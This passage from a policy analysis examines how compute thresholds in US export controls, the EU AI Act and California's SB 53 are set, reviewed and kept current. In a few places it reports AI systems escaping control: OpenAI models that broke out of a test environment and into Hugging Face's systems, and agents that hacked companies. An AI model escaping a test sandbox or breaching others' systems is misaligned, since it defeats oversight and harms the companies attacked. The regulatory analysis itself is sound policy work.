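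With the new formula, the bureau mostly gave up on controlling clusters. It wrote that the level took account of Chinese clusters already among the world's 500 fastest computers. It kept the controls on expensive specialised machines, which the United States and its partners could still hope to track. The bureau could not have decided what to control from a more accurate speed rating alone.

Replacing MTOPS took a long time. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had effectively judged it a poor measure in 1995. The Defense and Energy Departments tested alternatives in 2004, the Wassenaar countries agreed on the new formula in December 2005, and the President reported it to Congress in February 2006. Commerce had said in 2002 that replacing the unit would require a change in the law, but the administration sent its report under the existing 1998 act, so the legal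 obstacle may have been smaller than it looked.

While rewriting the rules, the bureau found outdated figures. One provision about processing times for licence applications still referred to 500 MTOPS, which officials had "repeatedly overlooked" when they raised the main threshold. Another control, aimed at countries that support terrorism, started at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of a 1980s Intel 386 chip. The bureau kept that threshold and converted it to the new unit, as 0.00001 weighted teraflops.

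Even with the new unit, the level needed regular increases. The Wassenaar countries agreed on one in December 2009, but the President did not send the required report to Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. Another report followed in June 2016 for an increase agreed in 2015, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

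### AI chips and the weights of AI models

In October 2022 the bureau began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its test combined a chip's computing speed with the speed of its connections to other chips, since developers train large models on thousands of linked chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its chip with slower connections, and the test stopped working. A year later the bureau dropped connection speed from the test and added a measure of computing speed per unit of chip area. This time it did not have to persuade Congress first.

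In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau extended the controls from hardware to the weights, or parameters, of AI models. It announced the rule in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the bureau created a new control category for the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

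The category started at 10^26 operations of training compute, the figure from Biden's 2023 executive order, but open-weight models were exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training had taken more than 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The reasoning, much the same as in the 1995 Stanford study, is that there is little point in restricting something buyers can already get elsewhere.

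This exemption could have kept the rule up to date without a committee or a report to Congress. Each time a developer published a stronger open-weight model, more closed models could have become exempt. The exemption would also have given foreign companies some influence over American controls, because a Chinese developer could have loosened them by publishing a strong enough open-weight model.

How quickly the exemption grew would have depended on whether officials compared models by training compute or by ability, just as the choice of unit had mattered for clusters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, matches GPT-5, although its estimated training compute is well below 10^26. It would have exempted nothing above 10^26 if officials had compared models by training compute, but it could have exempted any closed model up to the level of GPT-5 if they had compared them by ability.

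Some critics thought the rule would do little. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the rule's exemptions mattered more than its threshold and made the rule "largely symbolic". The post estimates that the 10^26 threshold was about double the training compute of the most advanced models at the time. The rule also allowed companies based in the United States and certain allied countries to export controlled weights to most destinations.

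The bureau never had to apply the exemption. In May 2025, before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule. The entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists the rule as defunct.

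## The EU AI Act's power to revise its threshold without a deadline

The United States withdrew its rule on model weights before the rule's threshold had time to go out of date. The European Union's threshold has lasted longer, having applied since 2 August 2025, and EU governments, technology companies and AI researchers have all called for a change. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold without a new law, but the AI Act sets no deadline for reviewing it. In late November 2026 the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP.

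### The legal test behind the number

The act classifies general-purpose models by what they can do and uses training compute as a shortcut. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

*Recital 111*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The test is relative, so a model meets it by matching the most advanced models, however dangerous or harmless those models are.

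The presumption no longer matches this test. A new model with the compute and ability of GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, would still trigger the presumption but would clearly fail the test.

The relative definition could also stop covering models that are still dangerous. A model that can help an amateur write effective malware in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028. But much better models will probably exist by then, so the older one may no longer have high-impact capabilities in the legal sense. A threshold that follows the frontier would also stop covering it.

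### Notification and rebuttal

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. *Recital 112*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the preamble, explains that companies plan large training runs and set aside the computing power well in advance, so they can usually tell beforehand that a model will meet the threshold. A company may therefore have to report a model that it hasn't finished training.

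With the notification, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it has to prove this. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission must reject them, and the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline to answer.

This route suits an unusual model, such as a very large one that does a single harmless job. It is less suited to an ordinary chatbot trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider would want to argue that the chatbot is years behind the best models, but that is now true of many models above the threshold, so it is not exceptional. The Commission might accept the argument anyway, but a provider could not count on it.

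A provider can argue against classification when it notifies the Commission, but a model that is near the frontier then will later fall behind. Article 52 lets providers ask for a reassessment only if the Commission classified the model by an individual decision. The Act has no explicit procedure for removing an aging model that was classified through the compute presumption.

In principle, the notification duty also covers models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations. It applies to every model with high-impact capabilities, and compute is only one way to show them. A provider would have to report a small model that matched the world's best. But the article doesn't name the benchmarks or scores that would count, so a provider could easily decide that its model falls short.

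### Designation below the threshold

The Commission doesn't have to rely on providers to come forward. It can designate a model by decision, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the main test covers. An annex lists seven criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces:

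- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other tests, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
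- the number of registered end users

The criteria for parameters, data and compute all measure size, so they do little to identify a small model that performs like a large one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, matches GPT-5 but falls just under the threshold. To designate it, the Commission would have to rely on test results and reach. Its reach is hard to measure because anyone can download the model, and a company that runs its own copy doesn't have to register with DeepSeek. A weak but popular chatbot could also easily pass 10,000 business users.

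A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a systemic-risk designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. Each request must give new, detailed and objective reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of all systemic-risk models and keep it current, leaving out trade secrets.

### The scientific panel

The alerts come from a scientific panel that the act created to advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes the panel's membership rules. The panel has up to 60 members, who serve two-year renewable terms. Each EU country has one to three members, as do the neighbouring countries in the EU's single market. Members must be independent of AI companies and publicly declare their interests.

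The panel can vote by simple majority to send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the systemic-risk test or poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". Article 90 of the Act requires the alert to give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The European Commission "may" then investigate, after informing the European AI Board, a committee of national representatives.

In the United States, the EPA has to explain any important departure from its air-quality committee's advice, and judges can review the explanation. Article 90 does not require the Commission to give reasons for ignoring an alert. The panel publishes its opinions, so silence would be embarrassing, but that would constrain the Commission less than a court case.

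The panel also depends on the Commission for evidence. If a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the AI Office to formally request documents from a company, but the Office can refuse. This could matter a lot, since leading developers no longer publish their compute figures.

The institute lists advising on which models pose systemic risk and how to test them among the panel's tasks. It doesn't mention recommending a replacement for the 10^25 threshold, though advice on classification could probably include that. Recital 111 says only that the AI Office should "engage with" scientists, industry, civil society and other experts when the threshold changes.

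The Commission opened applications for the panel in June 2025 and announced its 60 members on 1 June 2026, so for the first ten months in which the threshold applied, no panel existed to send an alert or give an opinion. The members' terms all end in 2028. A Commission that wanted different advice could then replace most of them without dismissing anyone, which would be more discreet than the way EPA Administrators have replaced their advisers.

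### Changing the number by delegated act

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It does this by delegated act, a measure by which the Commission changes non-essential parts of a law on the legislature's behalf. Article 97 sets out the procedure. In July 2026, legislators restated that article in an amending regulation, which is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

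Once the Commission adopts the act, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If both say early that they won't object, the change can take effect sooner. Article 97 lets them accept or reject the new figure but not amend it.

A change therefore takes effect three to six months after the Commission adopts it, unless Parliament or the Council objects. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest would grow by about half in three months and slightly more than double in six, which is tolerable. The EPA's court-ordered review of particulates in the 1990s took more than three years, though most of that was scientific work the Commission would also have to do in some form before adopting an act.

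Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. Otherwise it lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

Deciding what "state of the art" requires is harder. Article 51 mentions better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which can be a reason to raise it. The Commission could therefore defend lowering the threshold, raising it, or leaving it unchanged.

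It can also use a delegated act to add benchmarks and indicators to the test. That would help with small, capable models, because their providers would know which results oblige them to notify. Dropping compute entirely would probably need a new law. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU's technology commissioner, cites settled case law that only the legislature can adopt the essential rules on a subject. Replacing compute as the basis for the whole class might count as essential, though changing the threshold number is unlikely to.

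### The reviews that have dates

The act has plenty of review deadlines. The table combines those in the European Commission's *Article 112* with the one in Article 97.

| What the Commission must review | When |
|---|---|
| Lists of high-risk uses and banned practices | Every year |
| Broad categories of high-risk use, transparency duties, and supervision | By August 2028, then every four years |
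| The AI Office's powers and resources | By August 2028 |
| Standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | By August 2028, then every four years |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | By August 2028, then every three years |
| Its own powers to adopt delegated acts | By about November 2028 |
| The whole act | By August 2029, then every four years |
| Enforcement | By August 2031 |
| The 10^25 threshold | No date |

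The report due in November 2028 must cover the power to change the threshold, so the Commission will presumably have to say whether it has used that power. The general review in 2029 could also consider the threshold. Both come more than four years after the act became law, and neither has to end in a decision on the 10^25 figure. Article 112 also requires the AI Office to develop a method for assessing risk, but only for the high-risk uses, the bans and the transparency duties.

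Strangely, the Act requires a yearly check of the list of banned practices but not of the threshold, the number most exposed to technical change. Legislators may have thought a deadline unnecessary because the threshold could be revised at any time. The American export law of 1979 had a similar weakness. It allowed the Commerce Department to make yearly increases for fast computers, but the department apparently never did.

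The lack of a date also makes the duty hard to enforce. Plaintiffs under the Clean Air Act only had to show that a deadline had passed without action. Anyone asking an EU court to rule that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the threshold would have to prove that a change had become "necessary", and the Commission could reply that the evidence is mixed.

### From the planned briefing to December 2026

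The Commission was considering a change before the threshold began to apply. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 30 July 2025, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that the Commission would brief national governments on its plan at an AI Board meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, supported revising the threshold and adding a way for companies to rebut the classification. Article 52 already allowed companies to do this, so the experts presumably wanted an easier way.

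The Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider plan to simplify EU digital law. That made sense procedurally, because a delegated act is much quicker than new legislation. The plan, published that November as the Digital Omnibus, therefore did not change the 10^25 threshold. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the plan had missed a chance to raise "the outdated compute threshold", according to Euronews (2025).

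An internal Commission document from early 2026 set out which follow-up rules to work on that year. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. But both that article and Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) report that the Commission had "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating a model, though LexisNexis adds that this did not necessarily rule them out for the year.

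On 9 April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not promised to update the threshold, so any review had yet to produce a commitment. Bertuzzi also wrote that experts and governments had urged an update and that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

Parliament and the Council then amended the act through a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. It changed dozens of provisions and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but left Articles 51, 52, 90 and 112 unchanged. It kept the Commission's power to revise the threshold on the same five-year terms and set no deadline for using it.

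In late November 2026, the Commission's online text of Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25, with no sign of an amendment. So no delegated act had changed the number almost 16 months after it began to apply. Even if the Commission adopted one in December, the change would normally not take effect until March 2027 or later.

There is no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model by decision either. An online claim that it had designated three by May 2026 has no Commission source to support it. Designated models are easy to confuse with those the act covers automatically because of their compute.

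In the late 1990s, pressure from computer companies led the American government to raise its export threshold five times in two and a half years. Similar pressure has not yet changed the EU's threshold. One likely reason is that the American threshold blocked sales until the government issued a licence, whereas a company can still sell a model above 10^25 in the EU. Another may be that the EU's duties had little force until recently. They applied from August 2025, but companies had a further year to comply, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

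### Raising it, keeping it or relying on designation

The argument for a higher threshold rests on the act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. By that definition, the threshold that covered GPT-4 in 2023 now covers far too many models. The Commission could raise it in proportion to the compute used for the largest model. The original threshold was a little under half of GPT-4's estimated compute, and the same share of Grok 4's, the largest that Epoch AI has estimated, would be about 2.4 × 10^26 floating-point operations. Officials could then focus on the few companies developing the most advanced models.

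France and Germany's wish to help local companies is a weaker reason to raise the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral AI has had a model slightly above 10^25 since 2024, and a small increase would put that model below the threshold. But Article 51 allows changes that reflect the state of the art, so a delegated act that the Commission defended mainly as relief for European companies would be open to challenge. Recital 111 gives the Commission some room because it mentions "industrial changes" as well as technological ones.

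If compute no longer tracks ability, raising the threshold would exclude strong models along with weak ones. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that even an increase to 10^26, the American figure, would remove the presumption for GPT-5 but keep it for the weaker GPT-4.5.

Keeping the threshold at 10^25 avoids that, and the main burden is paperwork and officials' time. It also gives companies a stable figure when they plan training runs. But it doesn't cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro and similar models just below the threshold, and there will be more of them as training methods improve. Supporters of the current figure would also have to explain why a company should evaluate and report on a chatbot that is several years behind.

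Some critics object to using a single number at all. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that the act began with technology-neutral rules for particular uses of AI and moved away from that approach when legislators added compute thresholds for general-purpose models. The German government wants criteria beyond computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. The Commission could partly meet that demand now by adding benchmarks through a delegated act.

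The Commission could raise the threshold and still cover small, capable models by designating them individually. Ordinary models below the new threshold would leave the class. On paper, the act supports this well. The letter to the commissioner calls the scheme "clear" because a model below the threshold can still enter the class by decision.

In practice, designation is much slower and more demanding than a presumption. A presumption requires the provider to come forward and prove its model is safe, while designation requires the Commission to notice the model, gather evidence, apply seven criteria of uncertain weight and defend the result. The Commission may not learn what a model can do until people are using it. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that systemic risk in the act works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for what regulators don't know about these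 models. That leaves the Commission free to designate unexpected cases, but it also gives companies plenty of grounds to contest a designation.

So raising the threshold looks premature until the Commission has shown that it can designate models below it. The two changes could be made together, with new benchmarks to guide providers. Reviewing the threshold while putting off work on the designation criteria, as apparently happened under the 2026 priorities, is the wrong order.

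Someone can support revising the threshold and still want strong enforcement. Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament signed an open letter asking the Commission to make full use of its powers over systemic-risk models, according to CERNAI, an academic centre whose director also signed.

### The staff available

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible had only 36 people in late July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In September the New York Times put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people (cited in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

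Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 by June 2025, so the unit has roughly one person for each model on that old list. The same staff must also evaluate new models and deal with incidents. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was legally unclear to officials whether the act covered the incident, because it generally exempts testing before release. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

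The July regulation added to the AI Office's work by giving it sole responsibility for many AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The regulation also requires the office to have "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding still depends on the EU's budget negotiations.

The shortage strengthens the case for dropping ordinary models from the systemic-risk class, but it also makes it harder to rely on designation to catch the dangerous ones. The Commission has until August 2028 to report on whether the AI Office has enough resources.

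## California's yearly review and the New York and Illinois laws

Unlike the EU, California has set a deadline for this review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must re-examine the definitions that determine which developers are covered by SB 53, California's AI safety law. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays at 10^26 operations unless the Legislature passes another law. Two earlier proposals would have let state officials change it themselves.

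### From yearly regulations to yearly advice

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a way to update the compute figure. From January 2027 a new body, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued regulations every year so that the definition kept up with technology and covered the models with "the greatest risk of enabling critical harms".

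The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for that month's hearing, gives the committee's reasons, which support both lowering and raising the threshold. The best models of the time had used about a tenth of the threshold, and the committee thought it possible but unlikely that they could cause a catastrophe. As training data and model designs improved, a model trained with 10^25 operations might become able to cause one, and the threshold would then have to be lowered. Alternatively, models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless. In five years there might be models a thousand times that size, and checking the small ones would only overwhelm the division.

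The bill also transferred responsibility for a covered model to any other company that fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations or more. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible. The committee doubted this figure. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, while leaked specifications suggested that GPT-4 had originally been trained on 13 trillion tokens. Nobody knew how much fine-tuning it would take to make a safe model dangerous, so the committee wanted the division to be able to correct the threshold later.

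The division would have had no power to change the $100 million minimum, and the committee accepted that the Legislature might have to lower it as computing got cheaper. If chips keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a training run that costs $200 million today would cost less than $100 million within two years. Even if the division had cut the compute threshold to 10^25, it would still have missed any dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train. A later text of the bill, in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation each year, which would normally have raised the minimum while the price of computing fell.

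That text also required the Government Operations Agency, which oversees several state departments, to update the definition. According to Legiplex's legislative database, *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, a board had to approve the regulations before they took effect. If the agency had adopted no regulation by January 2027, the original definition would have stayed in force until it did.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill was not adaptable enough and that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), the group advised against relying on any single threshold and pointed to the EU's alternative criteria and scientific panel as ways to catch models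 that a fixed number misses. Whatever measures lawmakers chose, the group wanted them to create mechanisms for updating the numbers and for changing "the metrics altogether".

SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, at first did roughly that. According to the committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from July of that year, the attorney general would have redefined "large developer" by regulation by January 2027 and every year after that. The analysis describes this as a power in one place and a duty in another. The committee reasoned that more efficient training might reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, and that compute might stop being the best proxy for risk. The attorney general could therefore have added model capabilities or a developer's financial resources to the definition. As in SB 1047, the old definition would have stayed in force until a new one was ready.

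The attorney general could not have used this power to cover developers that were poorly funded or far behind the frontier, however dangerous their models. If such developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. So the draft dealt well with a threshold that had become too low, but less well with dangerous abilities spreading to small companies.

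A second committee analysis of *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists the removal of the attorney general's power among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups opposed the bill outright, and three more opposed it unless it was amended. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. The committee kept its reasons for updating the definition almost word for word, but now used them to support a yearly report.

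| Version | Who acts each year | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Frontier Model Division, later the Government Operations Agency | Change the compute thresholds by regulation | Could not change the $100 million minimum |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney general | Redefine "large developer" by regulation | Could not add small developers or those far behind the frontier |
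| SB 53 as enacted | Department of Technology | Recommend new definitions | Only the Legislature can adopt them |

The July version would have let the attorney general decide both which companies the law covers and which to sue. A company might reasonably object to one official holding both powers. Giving the power over coverage to a different agency, as SB 1047 did, would address that objection.

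The September amendments that removed the power to revise the threshold also made the threshold matter more. Under the July draft, a developer that had crossed 10^26 even once would have had to publish a transparency report for each new foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) it released, whatever the model's size. The enacted law requires these reports only for models that are themselves above 10^26. GPT-5, which came out before SB 53 took effect, illustrates the difference. If Epoch AI's rough estimate of its compute is right, a similar release today would need no report, even though OpenAI had already crossed the threshold with GPT-4.5.

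### What the Legislature can do with the advice

The definition decides who has legal duties, and some people will think elected lawmakers should make that choice. The law also limits how much of the choice they can hand to an agency. But requiring legislation makes updates slower. If the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and the Legislature passes a bill that autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. At the recent average growth rate, the largest training runs would be five times bigger by then.

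A bill to change the definition would also open the rest of SB 53 to renegotiation. Industry groups won a long list of concessions in 2025, and supporters of the law might prefer an outdated threshold to another round of bargaining. Similarly, the House of Representatives voted in 2003 to keep the outdated MTOPS unit in the law on computer exports.

The Legislature can also ignore the report. Section 22757.14, which sets up California's review, does not require lawmakers to vote on the recommendations or reply to them, whereas the EPA must explain why it departs from its air-quality committee's advice. The law requires more of large developers, which must review their own safety frameworks, including the capability thresholds in them, at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

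### The three definitions and five factors

The California Department of Technology has published the text of section 22757.14 on its page about the review. The department must recommend whether and how to update three definitions so that they reflect current technology, scientific literature and widely accepted standards.

California defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This deals with one cause of drift, the move of computing into later training stages, but the definition leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions.

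A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, and a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties, but smaller ones must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models.

Under the section, the first definition should also cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", the second developers who are at the frontier, and the third those that are well resourced. SB 1047 would have aimed its updates at the models with the greatest risk of causing serious harm. The new wording is closer to the EU's relative test, and like that test it could stop covering a dangerous model once better ones appear. A department that followed the wording closely would have good grounds to raise the threshold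 as training runs grew, but weaker grounds to lower it to cover small models. It does have some discretion, because it must also consider evidence relevant to the purposes of the whole law, which addresses catastrophic risk.

The department has to take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
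- whether developers can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether someone other than the developer can verify it

The last three closely match the 2025 working group's criteria for comparing thresholds: how early a developer can determine its status, how measurable the threshold is, and whether outsiders can check it.

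Compute does much better on timing and simplicity than any test of ability, which can't be run until the model exists. Revenue also does well, since the law uses the previous year's figure. If timing and simplicity matter most, the department will probably keep compute as the measure and debate only where to set the threshold.

Ease of verification is a weaker argument for compute thresholds than it used to be. A company that rents out the chips can still check the total, as Heim and Koessler point out, but the public can't do so for most of the leading models of 2026, which have no published compute estimate. Anyone with access to a released model can run a benchmark on it. The department could recommend using compute to decide who is covered before training, and test results after release to add strong models that fell below the threshold. The September analysis says the department may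 propose criteria based on capabilities, so the law allows this. The combination would be more complicated than a single number, which counts against it under the fourth factor.

### How the department gathered its evidence

The Department of Technology is an unusual choice for this work because its main job is to approve and oversee the state government's own IT projects. The section does not give it a standing panel of scientists like the EPA's or the EU's, so it depends on its own staff and on what outsiders submit.

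The department collected comments through an online form, with a box for each of the three definitions and one for anything else. It offered information sessions and a mailing list, and said it would consider only comments that arrived through the form before 1 June 2026. It may publish all the responses with the senders' names.

For that reason the department told people not to include confidential or proprietary information. This is fair to contributors but leaves the department without the figures it most needs. A reviewer deciding whether 10^26 is still the right number would want to know how much compute the leading developers used for their latest models and how those models performed on dangerous tasks. Companies generally treat their compute figures as a trade secret. The transparency report that SB 53 requires for a new model must give its release date, languages, intended uses and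 a few similar facts, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The committee's list of required contents does not include training compute.

The June cutoff also fell seven months before the report was due. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, too late for anyone to mention it in a comment. The department can consider later events on its own, because the law requires it to assess "recent evidence", but the experts who commented in the spring have had no formal chance to revise their views.

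The state's list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature includes this report as *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, due every January until 2039. As of August 2026, the list showed nothing filed. In early December, less than a month before the due date, there was still no sign of the report or the comments.

### The two-month review of autumn 2026

While the department was working on its report, Newsom ordered a second review that moved much faster. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, cited attempts to use AI to make bioweapons and AI agents that had defeated companies' security and hacked other companies. The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with national experts and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. It had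 to consider at least four ideas:

- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' labs
- having independent bodies check the safety documents that companies must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover more losses of control

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that this revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. It did not revive the part that let an agency update the threshold. The four topics do not include the compute figure or the revenue test, although the words "at least" allowed the agency to consider them.

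The state published the recommendations on 18 November, two months after the order. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's announcement, lists four outside experts whom the agency consulted: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The report proposes independent testing at every stage from training to release, wider incident reporting, and power for the state to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. It also proposes letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

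An expert review can evidently produce detailed proposals in two months, while the EPA's court-ordered review of particulates in the 1990s took more than three years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EPA, which had to publish a legally binding limit and defend it in court. The California agency only had to give advice, and its order included a short list of ideas to start from and did not require public comment. But the Department of Technology is also only giving advice, and its first report is due more than 15 months after the Legislature assigned the task. The two-month review was probably faster mainly because it had a definite question, named experts and a governor who wanted an answer.

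It is unclear how far the recommendations would change the law's scope. The announcement says that the state should set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would extend some duties to developers far below the 10^26 threshold, which would no longer determine whether a developer has any duties. But the sentence contrasts standards set by the state with standards that companies set for themselves, and the order behind the announcement refers to "large frontier developers" and "frontier AI companies", so "all" may mean only the companies that SB 53 already covers. The announcement gives no replacement for the 10^26 figure.

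The threshold would matter much more if the recommendations became law. At present, a company just above it has to publish documents and report incidents. Under the new proposals, it might also have to submit to independent testing and obey a shutdown order. If lawmakers add these duties without revisiting the definition, a company with an ordinary large model could face all of them while a company with a more capable model trained with less compute faced none.

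They will be able to do both together in January, when the department's report on the definitions is due and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Becerra has promised to act quickly on the recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

One bill would bring back the power to adjust numbers without a new law. State senator Josh Becker announced the "pacing" legislation in early December, in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. It would limit the share of computing power that the biggest AI companies can spend on self-improving AI, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing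 Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but didn't name them. Quarterly adjustment would be far quicker than anything in SB 53, but it would apply only to the limits on those companies, not to the 10^26 threshold.

### Which companies to cover

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gives advice on putting SB 53 into practice. Singer and colleagues count which companies to cover among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks "for years to come". They see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose what they find, and government bodies check those disclosures.

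If the aim is to gather evidence, there is a good case for setting a fairly low threshold for reporting duties. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below 10^26 operations, so the state may learn little about the small, capable models that a revised definition might need to cover. A reviewer would then have plenty of evidence about models above the threshold but hardly any about whether the threshold is in the right place. Heavier duties, such as on-site auditors, could start at a higher threshold. SB 53 already has two levels of duty, but it separates them by revenue, which is a better measure of what a company can afford than of what its model can do.

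*Trust but Verify* also shows how small the pool of experts is. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 working group and contributed to the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic. One of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services. All three worked on the report before changing jobs. Still, a permanent panel for California would have to find people who know the subject and have no stake in the result, a problem that has troubled the EPA's air-quality committee.

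### Three states with one number

New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that the three laws have similar provisions on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls them "harmonized approaches". All three currently set the compute threshold at 10^26. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027, so neither state has experience revising its threshold yet.

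California's review will not update the New York and Illinois laws. The Department of Technology reports to California's Legislature, so New York and Illinois would have to change their own laws to follow its advice. Section 22757.14 also does little to keep the three states' laws consistent. It directs the department to consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules but doesn't mention other states' laws. Officials from New York or Illinois could have sent comments like anyone else.

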